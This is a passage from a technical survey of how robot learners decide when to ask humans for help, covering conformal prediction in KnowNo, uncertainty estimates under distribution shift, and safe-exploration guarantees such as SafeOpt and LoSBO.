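Chernova and Veloso's thresholds were sensible rules of thumb, but they didn't guarantee an error rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) provided that guarantee in *Robots That Ask For Help* with a system called KnowNo. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers with a known chance of containing the right one.

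A language model suggests four possible next steps for an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave". KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. Conformal prediction removes the options below a threshold. If exactly one is left, the robot does it. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from calibration cases, for which a person has already marked the right option. Suppose the builders want the set to contain the right option 80% of the time, and they have nine calibration cases. From highest to lowest, the probabilities the model gave the right option in these cases were 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%. With *n* cases and a target of 1 − ε, the threshold is the value at position (*n* + 1)(1 − ε) in this list, rounding up if necessary. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold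 is 30%.

The robot hears "place the bowl in the microwave" and sees two bowls. The model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal one 35%. Both are above 30%, so the robot asks which bowl the user means. If the user had said "the plastic bowl", the model might have given it 88% and the metal one 7%, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

If the new case is drawn from the same source as the other nine, the probability the model gives the new case's right option is equally likely to land in any of ten positions: above all nine values, between two neighbours, or below them all. In eight of the ten it is above 30%, so the right option stays in the set 80% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

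With a worse model, the robot can still meet its target, but it asks for help more often. In tests based on an office kitchen, Ren and colleagues set a target success rate of 85%. With Google's PaLM 2, the robot asked for help in 67% of cases. With OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, which was biased against the first two options on the list, it met the target but asked in 86% of cases. The guarantee can make up for poor calibration, but if the model can't tell right options from wrong ones, the robot has to ask nearly all the time.

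Even with a reasonable model, a robot can need a lot of help. A real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. When it could ask for help, it succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help, but it asked at least once in 92% of those trials.

The guarantee has three other limits. First, it covers the choice of plan, not its execution. In the kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. Second, it is an average over all cases. Suppose a robot with an 80% target asks for help in 60 cases out of 100. In those 60, the person can stop it if no option is right, so all 20 permitted errors could fall among the 40 cases it handles alone, and half of those decisions would be wrong. Third, the guarantee counts all errors equally, whether the robot moves the wrong block or puts a metal bowl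 in the microwave, so it limits *p*, but *L* still needs a separate limit.

### When new cases don't resemble the old ones

The counting argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the robot moves to a kitchen where the model is often 90% sure of the wrong option, the set in those cases will contain only that option, and the robot will act without asking. A different change could lower all the probabilities and make the robot ask constantly. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists ordinary causes of such changes, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and operators who behave differently.

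*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) tested conformal thresholds on a robot arm in a toy kitchen. A single network, called a vision-language-action model, controlled the arm by turning camera images and a plain-language instruction directly into movements. The researchers set the thresholds to miss at most 20% of the steps where the robot needed help. Under familiar conditions, a threshold on the model's uncertainty caught 82% of those steps, as intended, but only about a third of its alarms were justified. A small network trained on an expert's step-by-step labels caught 78%, and 80% of its alarms were justified.

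Karli and colleagues then rearranged the kitchen and added new objects. The conformal thresholds still caught most of the steps where the robot needed help, but they raised so many false alarms that their overall accuracy was close to chance. When a guarantee fails, false alarms are safer than missed steps, provided that people keep responding to the alarms.

Learning causes the same problem, because a robot that improves from the answers it receives will act differently and so meet different situations. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) makes this point about models that predict the effects of a robot's actions. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a conformal threshold to decide when a learner should consult an expert, and acknowledges that there is no formal guarantee once the learner's policy changes. This is a problem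 for a gate that should open as the system learns, because each round of learning weakens the evidence behind the threshold. The builders can recalibrate, but they need new labelled cases to do so, and Ren and colleagues took between 1.5 and 4 hours to label 400.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), KnowNo's most direct successor, includes this step and also drops the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. The robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, and has a vision-language model describe those outcomes in words. Conformal prediction then selects the plausible options from among these movements and "none of the above". If it selects a single movement, the robot carries it out. If it selects several options, the robot asks the user a question. If it selects only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take the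 controls and correct its movement. The robot learns from the correction, and the researchers then recalibrate it.

With the new method, people had to intervene in 5% to 6% of steps on two real tasks. The figure was 6% to 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% to 26% when disagreement between several networks triggered requests for help. Networks can disagree about how to grasp a cup even when every grasp would work, so these requests are often unnecessary. The comparison slightly favors the new method because a question to the user counted as only one step. For ambiguous instructions, calibration and questions raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, but that is a difference of only three trials out of 20 per task.

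A robot can ask an expert for help when it is uncertain. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares a robot that does this with one that asks equally often but at random moments. The number of requests has to be equal because any robot that gets more help is likely to succeed more often. The robot that asked when uncertain did better, so the timing of the requests mattered as well as their number.

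### The person at the other end

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly, and the theorems by Plaut and colleagues on asking for help also rely on a dependable mentor. Real helpers get tired of alerts and may not understand the robot's situation. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that explore tunnels while a remote operator supervises. Too many requests cause alert fatigue, too few leave the operator unaware of what is happening, and a late request may come after the robot is beyond rescue.

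One robot learned from 134 simulated missions to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much it would make with a person's help. It then asked for help when that was likely to make a difference. The alternative was a fixed rule that sent an alert if, for example, the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds. In simulation and in a study with real operators, the learned approach led to more efficient exploration and fewer unnecessary alerts, and it helped novices without hindering experts.

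Jiang and colleagues measured helpfulness by how much new ground the robot covered afterwards. An operator who stopped it from driving into a hole might therefore count as unhelpful. To use this approach for safety, a designer would need to credit people for the accidents they prevent.

### When stopping is dangerous

Chernova and Veloso assumed that the robot could pause, and their simulator froze the traffic whenever the car asked for help. If a teacher takes five seconds to look up and answer, a real car at 60 mph travels more than 130 metres before the answer arrives. Stopping in the lane to wait could itself cause a crash. A drone can hover only until its battery runs low, and a walking robot that freezes mid-stride may fall over.

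A robot that asks for help therefore needs a fallback while it waits, as the Friday assistants did. The fallback might be a recovery policy that first takes the robot somewhere safe. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggested calling a person instead of using a recovery policy. That could work for an arm that can hold still above a table, but the answer would come too late for a car that is already skidding.

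When a robot can wait safely, it learns more by asking for help than by retreating. The answer shows the robot the right action in the situation where it was unsure. Retreating keeps it out of trouble but doesn't show it how to do the job there, so it may have to retreat again next time.

Human attention is limited, though. Chernova and Veloso point out that robots that wait when unsure let one teacher train several at once. Suppose ten robots each need a person 6% of the time, about the rate that Yuan and colleagues achieved. If the requests are independent, two or more robots will need help at the same moment about 12% of the time. But if the robots run the same software in the same warehouse and the lighting changes, all ten may need help at once.

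## Do uncertainty estimates rise when a system is about to be wrong?

A robot that slows down, backs away or asks for help when it is uncertain needs an uncertainty estimate that rises before it makes a mistake. Researchers check estimates in three ways. A novelty test checks whether the estimate is higher for inputs unlike the training data. A ranking test checks whether it is higher for cases that go wrong than for cases that go right (discrimination). A calibration test checks whether the estimated chance of error matches how often errors occur. An estimate can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

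A numerical risk limit works only if the uncertainty estimates are calibrated. Suppose the 10 kg robot may risk an expected 0.2 joules per run, and it always estimates the chance of a crash at a tenth of the true value. It still ranks situations correctly from safest to riskiest. But where the true chance of a crash is 20%, it estimates 2%, drives at 1.4 m/s and risks an expected 2 joules, ten times its limit.

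When a robot hands cases to a supervisor with limited time, its uncertainty estimates only need to rank the cases by how likely the robot is to be wrong. If the supervisor can take 10 cases out of 100, the robot sends the 10 with the highest estimates, and dividing every estimate by ten wouldn't change which cases it sends. If the robot instead hands over every case above a fixed threshold, the scale of the estimates matters too, because a threshold that works in one building is too high in another where all the estimates come out lower.

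A speed limit based on uncertainty needs estimates that rank situations by how likely the system is to be wrong and that keep the same scale across environments. Kahn and colleagues multiplied the spread of their networks' scores by a caution setting. Engineers can tune that setting by trial and error to correct for a spread that is always too small, but not for one that is about right in the laboratory and far too small in a forest.

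In all of these uses, engineers treat novelty as a proxy for the chance of error because they can measure it before anything has gone wrong, whereas ranking and calibration tests need failures to compare the estimates with.

### Distance from the training data

Ensembles and dropout detect novelty indirectly, through disagreement between predictions. Another approach measures how far a new input lies from the training examples. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) does this for SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model for controlling robots. Before choosing a movement, the network converts each input into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Inputs that the network processes similarly have embeddings close together.

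The similarity of two embeddings a distance *d* apart is exp(−*d*²/2ℓ²), where the bandwidth ℓ sets how near counts as near. The uncertainty of a new input is then

*u* = 1 − **k**ᵀ(**K** + *rI*)⁻¹**k**

Here **k** lists the new input's similarity to each training example, **K** lists the training examples' similarities to one another, and *r* is a small constant such as 0.001. With one training example, and ignoring *r*, the formula reduces to *u* = 1 − exp(−*d*²/ℓ²). The uncertainty is 0 at the example, about 0.63 one bandwidth away and about 0.98 two bandwidths away.

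More examples lower the uncertainty only if they add new information. For an input one bandwidth from a training example, adding a second example one bandwidth away on the opposite side cuts the uncertainty from 0.63 to 0.35. Adding a copy of the first example instead leaves it at about 0.63, because **K** accounts for the redundancy between the two.

The formula doesn't use outcomes, so engineers can apply it to a finished model without retraining it or waiting for it to fail, but it measures only novelty. It also misses differences the network hasn't learned to represent, a problem researchers call feature collapse. For example, a network whose training didn't require it to distinguish glass cups from plastic ones may give both nearly the same embedding, so the formula would rate a glass cup as familiar.

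### Networks that output their own evidence

An evidential network estimates its uncertainty in a single pass, without an ensemble or stored examples. Shithil and Liu used one as the safety critic that triggered retreats. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) introduced a version for predicting quantities. For each input, the network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β. The prediction is γ, the aleatoric variance is β/(α − 1), and the epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, which is meant to work like a count of imaginary observations behind the prediction. If α is 3 and β is 8, the aleatoric variance is 4. The epistemic variance is also 4 with one imaginary observation, but 0.04 with a hundred.

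Training rewards the network for fitting the data and adds a penalty equal to the size of each error times the total evidence, 2ν + α, so the network learns to output little evidence where it tends to be wrong. On one small dataset, it took 0.85 milliseconds per prediction, compared with more than 3 milliseconds for dropout or an ensemble of five.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) proved that many different values of ν fit the data equally well, so ν doesn't count anything. In practice, its value depends on how quickly the network learns each region, since large early errors push ν down. Regions with little data still tend to get high uncertainty, so the method works as a rule of thumb, but Meinert and colleagues concluded that only relative changes in the number mean anything.

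*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) works out exactly what a wide class of evidential classifiers learns. On familiar inputs, training pushes the total evidence towards a fixed target that depends on the number of categories and a setting the engineers choose. With ten categories and a setting of 0.01, the target is 10 + 1/0.01, or 110 imaginary observations, whether the network trained on a thousand images or a million. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink towards zero as data accumulate, but the uncertainty these classifiers learn never does. In experiments with increasingly large training samples, accuracy rose while epistemic uncertainty hardly moved.

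This is a serious defect in a gate that should open with practice. It may open once a type of situation stops being new, but it can't distinguish a little experience of it from a lot. Shen and colleagues argue that the methods are really novelty detectors. To fix this, they trained several networks on different subsets of the data, then trained one network to imitate the spread of their answers. The resulting uncertainty did fall with more data, but the method requires training all those networks.

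In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary network on each of 100 fresh training sets for a simple artificial problem and used the variation in the networks' predictions as a benchmark for evidential uncertainty. The evidential networks' uncertainty differed substantially from that variation, especially where there were no data. The setting that engineers choose acts as an "uncertainty budget" for the training data as a whole. Jürgens and colleagues add that many applications, such as spotting unfamiliar inputs, only require knowing which of two cases is more uncertain, which probably explains why evidential methods do well there.

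### Telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart

Because practice reduces only epistemic uncertainty, a gate would ideally receive a separate estimate of each kind. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested whether existing methods can produce these estimates by reimplementing 19 of them and running them on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand categories, and on the much smaller CIFAR-10.

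Twelve of the methods produce a range of plausible answers, and a standard formula splits the uncertainty in that range into an aleatoric part (inherent unpredictability) and an epistemic part (unfamiliarity). On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for all twelve, where 1 would mean that both put the images in the same order. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training data, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for a correlation of 0.45 at most. A robot using such an estimate would nearly always rate a corner as both unfamiliar and inherently unpredictable if it was either.

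The best novelty detector in the benchmark measured distance from the training data, after tuning on the type of image corruption used in the test. Its scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones on familiar images, and they were nearly unrelated to ambiguity, measured by disagreement among human labellers. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore suggest pairing the detector with an ordinary classifier's confidence. The correlation between the two was only 0.15. However, the detector lost its advantage when the corruption was just one step more severe than the level used for tuning.

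Different methods also did best on ranking and on calibration. Temperature scaling divides all of a network's raw scores by one constant, chosen on held-out data. It greatly improved calibration but ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than an ordinary network did.

### When conditions change

In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues corrupted the test images given to classifiers and found that calibration got worse as the corruption increased, though it worsened least for ensembles. The same problem appears in more recent benchmarks, which use realistic changes as well as artificial ones.

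In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on images from different scanners, populations, places and laboratory procedures. Ensembles still improved calibration, and models built on large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. For a single model, adding a few unrelated images to the calibration data was the most effective step. Methods designed for changed conditions were not necessarily better than simpler ones, and improving calibration under the new conditions often worsened it under the original ones.

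Recalibrating a model on familiar data does little to improve its confidence estimates on unfamiliar data. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which covers models for satellite images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy under heavy cloud stayed at 0.40 after temperature scaling. A method related to the distance formula above roughly halved the overconfidence. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports similar results for networks that detect objects around a car. Standard recalibration lost most of its benefit on corrupted inputs, and corrections that accounted for how unusual each input was did consistently better.

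The worst results come from engineering. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on predicting quantities such as the strength of concrete and the output of a power plant. Each method gave a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. When test and training data came from the same source, the conformal methods' ranges contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. When the test conditions were absent from training, such as older concrete or hotter weather, the ranges from the 11 methods that always gave an answer contained it only 40% to 75% of the time on average.

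In one test, methods had to predict the heating needs of buildings with more glass than any in the training data. Those that used decision trees predicted 22.8 kWh per square metre, the value they had learned for the most heavily glazed training buildings, when the true average was 25.4. Their ranges stayed narrow and contained the truth in 2% to 4% of cases. A distance-based method widened its ranges, as it should, but the amount depended on the choice of formula, and data on familiar buildings gave no basis for choosing one. On a dataset of ship engines, one version's ranges always contained the true value, but only because they were twice as wide as the whole spread of true values, which is too wide to be informative.

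The remaining method, a form of conformal prediction, could decline to answer, and did so 85% of the time in the new conditions. Declining is sensible there, but a robot that hands over 85% of its decisions saves little work. The method's remaining answers weren't always reliable either. For older concrete, it answered only 3% of cases, and its ranges contained the true value in 67% of those.

Averages can also hide larger errors in some groups of cases, even when conditions change only a little. Under a mild shift, an ensemble's ranges contained the truth 91% of the time overall, but 81% of the time in the worst group. In several datasets, Lawal and colleagues had grouped the cases by distance from the training conditions, so the worst group was the one furthest away, where a speed limit matters most.

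The way engineers split their data can make calibration fail even when operating conditions stay the same. For jet engines, the researchers calibrated each conformal method twice, once on engines the model had never seen and once on unused moments from engines in its training data. Calibrating on the training engines made the ranges 10% to 30% narrower but lowered coverage on new engines by 2 to 6 percentage points. By the same logic, the builders of an indoor robot should hold back whole buildings for calibration, not a random selection of moments from buildings in its training data.

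### Wrong numbers in the right order

A gate arguably needs ranking above all, and there is good evidence that poor probabilities can still rank cases well. In the engineering benchmark, the ensemble's ranges contained the true value only 60% of the time in new conditions, but wider ranges still went with larger errors, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. Mucsányi and colleagues corrupted ImageNet images until accuracy fell below 25%, and the estimates still separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before. On CIFAR-10, however, ranking deteriorated along with accuracy. The researchers suggest that ImageNet's much broader training data may explain the difference. If so, the ImageNet result may not apply to a robot with only 15 minutes of driving experience.

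A fixed threshold can fail even when the estimates rank cases perfectly by risk. Suppose a robot hands over every case with an estimated failure chance above 10%, and in a new warehouse the true chances are four times the estimates. The robot would handle a case estimated at 9% alone, with a 36% chance of failure. It could instead hand over the riskiest tenth of its cases, but then it would handle the rest alone even if most of them were dangerous. It is better to check some cases in the new warehouse and rescale the estimates. Lawal and colleagues think rescaling could work for ensembles, because the order in which ensembles rank cases is worth keeping. They didn't test whether a correction learned in the old conditions would work in the new ones.

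### One policy against two

Training a second copy of a large robot policy to see where the two disagree takes a lot of compute, so Keller and colleagues wanted to know whether the distance formula could do the same job with one policy. They tried two versions. The first measured distances between embeddings of the images, the instruction and the robot's position, and the second used the last stage of the network before it chooses a movement. For comparison, they trained a second policy and measured how much the two policies' planned movements differed.

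The tests used ten simulated household tasks, three of which the policies had practised. In one test, the researchers handed the most uncertain starting situations to a stronger policy trained on all ten tasks, which succeeded about 80% of the time. The original policy succeeded 24% of the time at first and about 50% after ten rounds of extra demonstrations. The researchers scored each uncertainty estimate by how much it improved on handing over situations at random, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is the best possible order in hindsight.

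| What decides the order of hand-overs | Score across all tasks | Score within each task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance between embeddings of the inputs | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Distance at the last stage before movement | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Disagreement between two policies | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | 0.52 | 0 |

One policy did as well as two across all tasks, and so did a simple count of how many demonstrations each task had. The count also predicted the policies' success rates on the ten tasks at least as well as any of the estimates did. Before the extra demonstrations, the policies almost always failed the seven tasks they had never practised and usually succeeded at the other three, so an estimate could score well just by recognising the seven. Keller and colleagues conclude that the standard test mostly rewards this. It is a useful ability, since nobody can count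 the demonstrations for a task that nobody has anticipated. But a robot that does one job all day needs to know which attempts at that job will fail, and there every estimate was weak. (The within-task scores come from after the extra demonstrations.)

Part of the reason is luck. By then, 44% of the variation in outcomes was between attempts that began in exactly the same situation. Even ranking situations by the stronger policy's gain in one actual trial scored only 0.27 when checked against further trials.

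They therefore created differences within tasks through changes such as rewording instructions, dimming the lights and blocking cameras. The within-task scores rose to 0.40 and 0.46 for the two distance versions and 0.40 for disagreement, so estimates can rank situations within a task when something visible distinguishes them. The stronger policy in this experiment had trained on the same kinds of disturbance, and it is unknown whether the estimates would also rank situations involving kinds it had not trained on.

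The estimates also helped decide what to teach next. After 75 requests for demonstrations, policies succeeded 54.7% of the time when the requests were chosen at random, 61.9% when they were chosen by disagreement, and 65.7% and 61.8% when they were chosen by the two distance versions. With only three training runs per method, the differences between the estimates may be noise, but the methods clearly differ in computing time. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes with the faster distance version and 38.8 minutes with disagreement. The distance versions also never selected the same demonstration twice, because *u* drops almost to zero once an example is in the training set.

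### Unfamiliar doesn't mean about to fail

Stronger signs of unfamiliarity tended to accompany larger drops in success, with a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.79 across the disturbances. But among the disturbances that the better distance version detected almost perfectly, some reduced success by less than 20 percentage points and others caused complete failure. It detected some changes to the scene only moderately well, and those reduced success by about 40 points. Mild camera noise raised one estimate without visible harm. A robot that slowed down in proportion to estimated novelty would therefore slow down more for harmless noise than for a displaced object.

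Handing over control also helps only if the helper would do better. When the robot's wrist camera was blacked out, the stronger policy succeeded half the time and the original never did. Moving the main camera hurt both about equally, so handing over gained little. When something partly hid the target object, the stronger policy did 9 points worse than the original. Ideally, hand-overs would be ranked by how much the helper would improve the result, which the robot's own uncertainty can only approximate.

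### An estimate that shrank with the step count

SmolVLA and many other recent robot policies start from random numbers and refine them into a movement over many small steps. Engineers can estimate how uncertain the movement is by estimating the uncertainty in the network's weights (its learned internal numbers) and tracking its effect through all the steps. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an error in BayesDiff, an earlier method for doing this.

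A network uses the same weights at every step, so an error in them accumulates, much as a compass that always points a few degrees too far east takes a walker further off course with every step. BayesDiff instead treats the errors as independent at each step, so most of them cancel. With *T* steps of size 1/*T* and an error of typical size σ in the direction of movement, a constant error gives a final variance of σ², while independent errors give *T* × (σ/*T*)², or σ²/*T*. Doubling the number of steps therefore halves the reported variance, although the robot has no new information.

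The new method tracks how the movement so far depends on the weights, which removes the shrinkage. On three simulated tasks, BayesDiff recovered only 6% to 23% of the variance found by sampling thousands of sets of weights, while the new method came within 0.2% of it. BayesDiff also ranked situations less accurately, correctly identifying at most 40% of the most and least uncertain ones, compared with 77% to 93% for the new method.

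Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues then used the estimate to raise an alarm during nine simulated household tasks that the robot failed between 30% and 70% of the time. Their better version judged 79% of runs correctly, the highest figure among methods that need only one trained policy. Even an accurate estimate of how uncertain the weights are can miss failures, because a run can also fail through bad luck or through something that all the plausible weights get wrong. The calculation also took 1.85 seconds per decision on this robot policy, long enough for a drone flying at 1.6 m/s to cover about 3 metres. The method is therefore better suited to choosing demonstrations in advance than to controlling speed.

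### Confident errors on familiar-looking inputs

Some errors occur on inputs that look familiar. One of the engineering datasets came from a cheap air-quality sensor on an Italian city road, next to an accurate reference instrument. The methods used data from March to November to learn to convert the sensor's readings into carbon monoxide levels, and then had to continue through the winter. At most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range on any one measurement, but the cold and the ageing of the sensor had changed how its readings related to carbon monoxide levels.

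The distance-based methods did worst here, although they had done best on conditions outside the training range. Their 95% ranges contained the true value only about 71% of the time, because the methods gave narrow ranges when training examples were nearby. Tests on unused data from before December had not revealed this problem.

The distance formula can also give a low uncertainty when a robot has learned the wrong thing. The uncertainty is close to zero at every training example, including those where the demonstrator made a mistake and those where the robot watched a correct demonstration but still can't do the task. An ensemble can also be confidently wrong if all its members learned from the same bad examples. When Chernova and Veloso's simulated car collided without asking for help, it was making a confident error too.

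Detection sometimes improves with a better choice of what to measure. Keller and colleagues gave their robot an instruction from one task in a scene from another. Separate measures for the images and the instruction detected nothing unusual, since the robot had seen both before, but measures that combined the two detected the mismatch almost every time. When the robot instead received a false report of its arm's position, off by 3 cm, one of the combined measures missed the error completely, but a separate measure for the position detected it every time.

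No uncertainty measure helps when the robot's inputs are all familiar and only the right response has changed. In that case, only outcomes can reveal the problem. If someone had compared the air-quality predictions with the reference instrument's readings for 20 separate hours that winter, about six of the true values would have fallen outside their 95% ranges, when only one was expected to.

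## Can a learner be guaranteed to avoid irreversible errors?

A learner that can discover errors only from their outcomes has to survive those outcomes to learn from them. A drone's broken propeller can be replaced, but a surgical robot that cuts an artery can't start the operation again. Researchers have proved that learners can avoid irreversible errors, at least with high probability, but all of these proofs rely on outside information, such as a starting point known to be safe or a mentor who answers questions.

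### Why trial and error fails

Most guarantees in learning theory concern regret, the gap between the reward a learner collects and the reward the best policy would have collected. A typical theorem shows that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. If it grows as the square root, it is about 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, so the average loss per step falls from 1% to 0.1%. To get this result, the learner has to keep trying actions it knows little about, since any of them might be the best, and this works only if no single mistake causes too large a loss.

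Theorists usually assume that the learner can recover from its errors. Some assume that it can always return to an earlier state, or that someone resets it after each attempt. Others measure regret only from the learner's current state. By that measure, a robot that has broken itself beyond repair has zero regret, because no action still open to it would do better. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms with guarantees of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter, where a trap is a state that permanently destroys value.

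Kosoy gives a minimal example. A learner has two actions, *a* and *b*. In one world, *a* earns a reward of 1 every time, while *b* leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In a second world, the actions are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which world it is in and picks *a* with probability *q* falls into the trap with probability 1 − *q* in the first world and *q* in the second. In at least one of them, its chance of falling into the trap is at least 50%. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because the learner can't tell the worlds apart until after it has chosen.

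If the learner had a third action that was known to be harmless but earned little reward, it could stay safe by never trying the other two, but then it would never find the good one. A useful guarantee therefore has to cover both safety and performance.

### Growing a safe region

One solution is to start from something safe and move outwards in small steps. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced an algorithm for this called SafeOpt. It looks for the best setting of a device or treatment without ever testing a setting whose outcome falls below a threshold *h*. It works as follows:

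1. The engineers supply at least one setting they know to be safe.
2. They also supply a slope limit *L*, the most the outcome can change per unit of change in the setting. (Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz constant.)
3. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the measurements so far to give each setting a confidence range. The bottom of the range, ℓ(*x*), is the worst plausible outcome at setting *x*.
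4. A new setting *x*′ counts as safe if ℓ(*x*) − *L* × *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h* for some setting *x* that already counts as safe, where *d* is the distance between the two.
5. SafeOpt considers the safe settings that might be the best one or might show that further settings are safe. It tests the one with the widest confidence range, then updates the model.

Sui and colleagues evaluated SafeOpt on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. In a simplified version of the second problem, suppose a patient rates comfort from 0 to 10, the rating must never fall below 5, and it changes by at most 2 points per milliamp. At 3 mA, the model predicts a rating between 7 and 8. The lowest plausible rating is 2 points above the threshold, so every current within 1 mA, from 2 to 4 mA, counts as safe. SafeOpt tests 4 mA, and the predicted range there narrows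 to between 6 and 7. The margin at 4 mA is therefore 1 point, which extends the safe region by half a milliamp, to 4.5 mA.

The steps get shorter as comfort approaches the threshold. If the assumed slope limit is too low, the steps are too long. With a true limit of 5 points per milliamp, comfort at 4 mA could have been as low as 2.

Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability the engineers choose, such as 99%, every test is safe and SafeOpt gets close to the best setting it can safely reach, which may not be the best setting overall. If currents between 5 and 6 mA are painful and 8 mA would be ideal, SafeOpt never reaches 8 mA, and neither could any other method that relied only on the slope limit and measurements inside the safe region.

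*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied SafeOpt to tuning a drone's flight controller, starting from settings known to be safe. SafeOpt suits tuning because it assumes that each test has no effect on the next. That assumption doesn't hold for a robot exploring a building, which may drive down a ramp and be unable to get back up.

### What the software left out

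Hardly anyone had run the algorithm that the proof covers. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reported in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced part of the theory with a rule of thumb.

The model's confidence range is its estimate plus or minus β times its standard deviation. The theoretical formula for β requires an upper bound on the norm of the unknown function, which measures how large and how wiggly the function is. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing this norm and found none that lets an engineer derive a bound from ordinary knowledge of a machine. The older formulas also gave ranges so wide that SafeOpt could barely explore. Programmers therefore set β to 2, 3 or 4.

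To test whether this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function. The table's final column shows how far above the safety threshold the chosen setting was, as a share of the best possible.

| Version | Runs with an unsafe test (average) | Runs with an unsafe test (worst function) | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
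| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeOpt, β set to 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound too low (2.5) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm bound (10) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound too high (20) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO, the proposed repair | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

The versions with a norm bound were designed to make an unsafe test in at most 1% of runs. When the bound was too low, SafeOpt stayed within that limit on average but exceeded it on one function by a factor of 13. An engineer tuning a single machine has only one function and can't tell whether SafeOpt will exceed the limit on it. A generous bound avoids unsafe tests but often leaves the algorithm stuck at the starting point.

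LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, removes the statistical model from the safety rule. It replaces ℓ(*x*) with the latest measurement minus *E*, the largest possible measurement error. If the patient reports 7.5 at 3 mA and reports are never off by more than 0.5, true comfort there is at least 7, so it is at least 5 anywhere within 1 mA. This argument involves no probability. LoSBO still uses the model to choose which safe setting to test next, so a bad model can waste tests but cannot make them unsafe.

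Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that LoSBO finds the best reachable setting, though it did well in their experiments. The method also depends entirely on the slope limit and the error bound. In the experiments, they calculated the slope limit from the true function and added 10%, which nobody can do with a real machine. The zeros in LoSBO's row therefore show that the rule works when its inputs are right.

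Researchers disagree about whether a slope limit is easier to obtain than a norm bound. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that engineers can't currently derive a norm bound from what they typically know. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) replies that the slope limit is similarly hard to estimate. It proposes over-estimating the norm from data instead, and gives its own safety proof. *PACSBO* (2024) also estimates the norm from data. But any estimate needs measurements, and Fiedler and colleagues point out that the measurements used to estimate the slope limit would themselves have to be safe.

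They also note that SafeOpt is the wrong tool where a crash only means a failed run, because an algorithm that allows a few crashes can explore more widely and may find a better setting. Engineers who can cap the severity of errors, as Kahn and colleagues did by making their robots crash at low speed, may not need this kind of guarantee.

### Learning from a mentor

The other main source of outside information is someone who already knows what to do. The robots that ask people for help do so to finish their tasks, and most have no proof about irreversible errors. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues set out to provide one. In their model, the agent sees a new situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, but the agent never observes that chance.

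The chance of avoiding an irreversible error over the whole period is the product of the chances of avoiding one at each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. A low average error rate is not enough, so Plaut and colleagues require the total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to shrink towards zero as the planned period gets longer.

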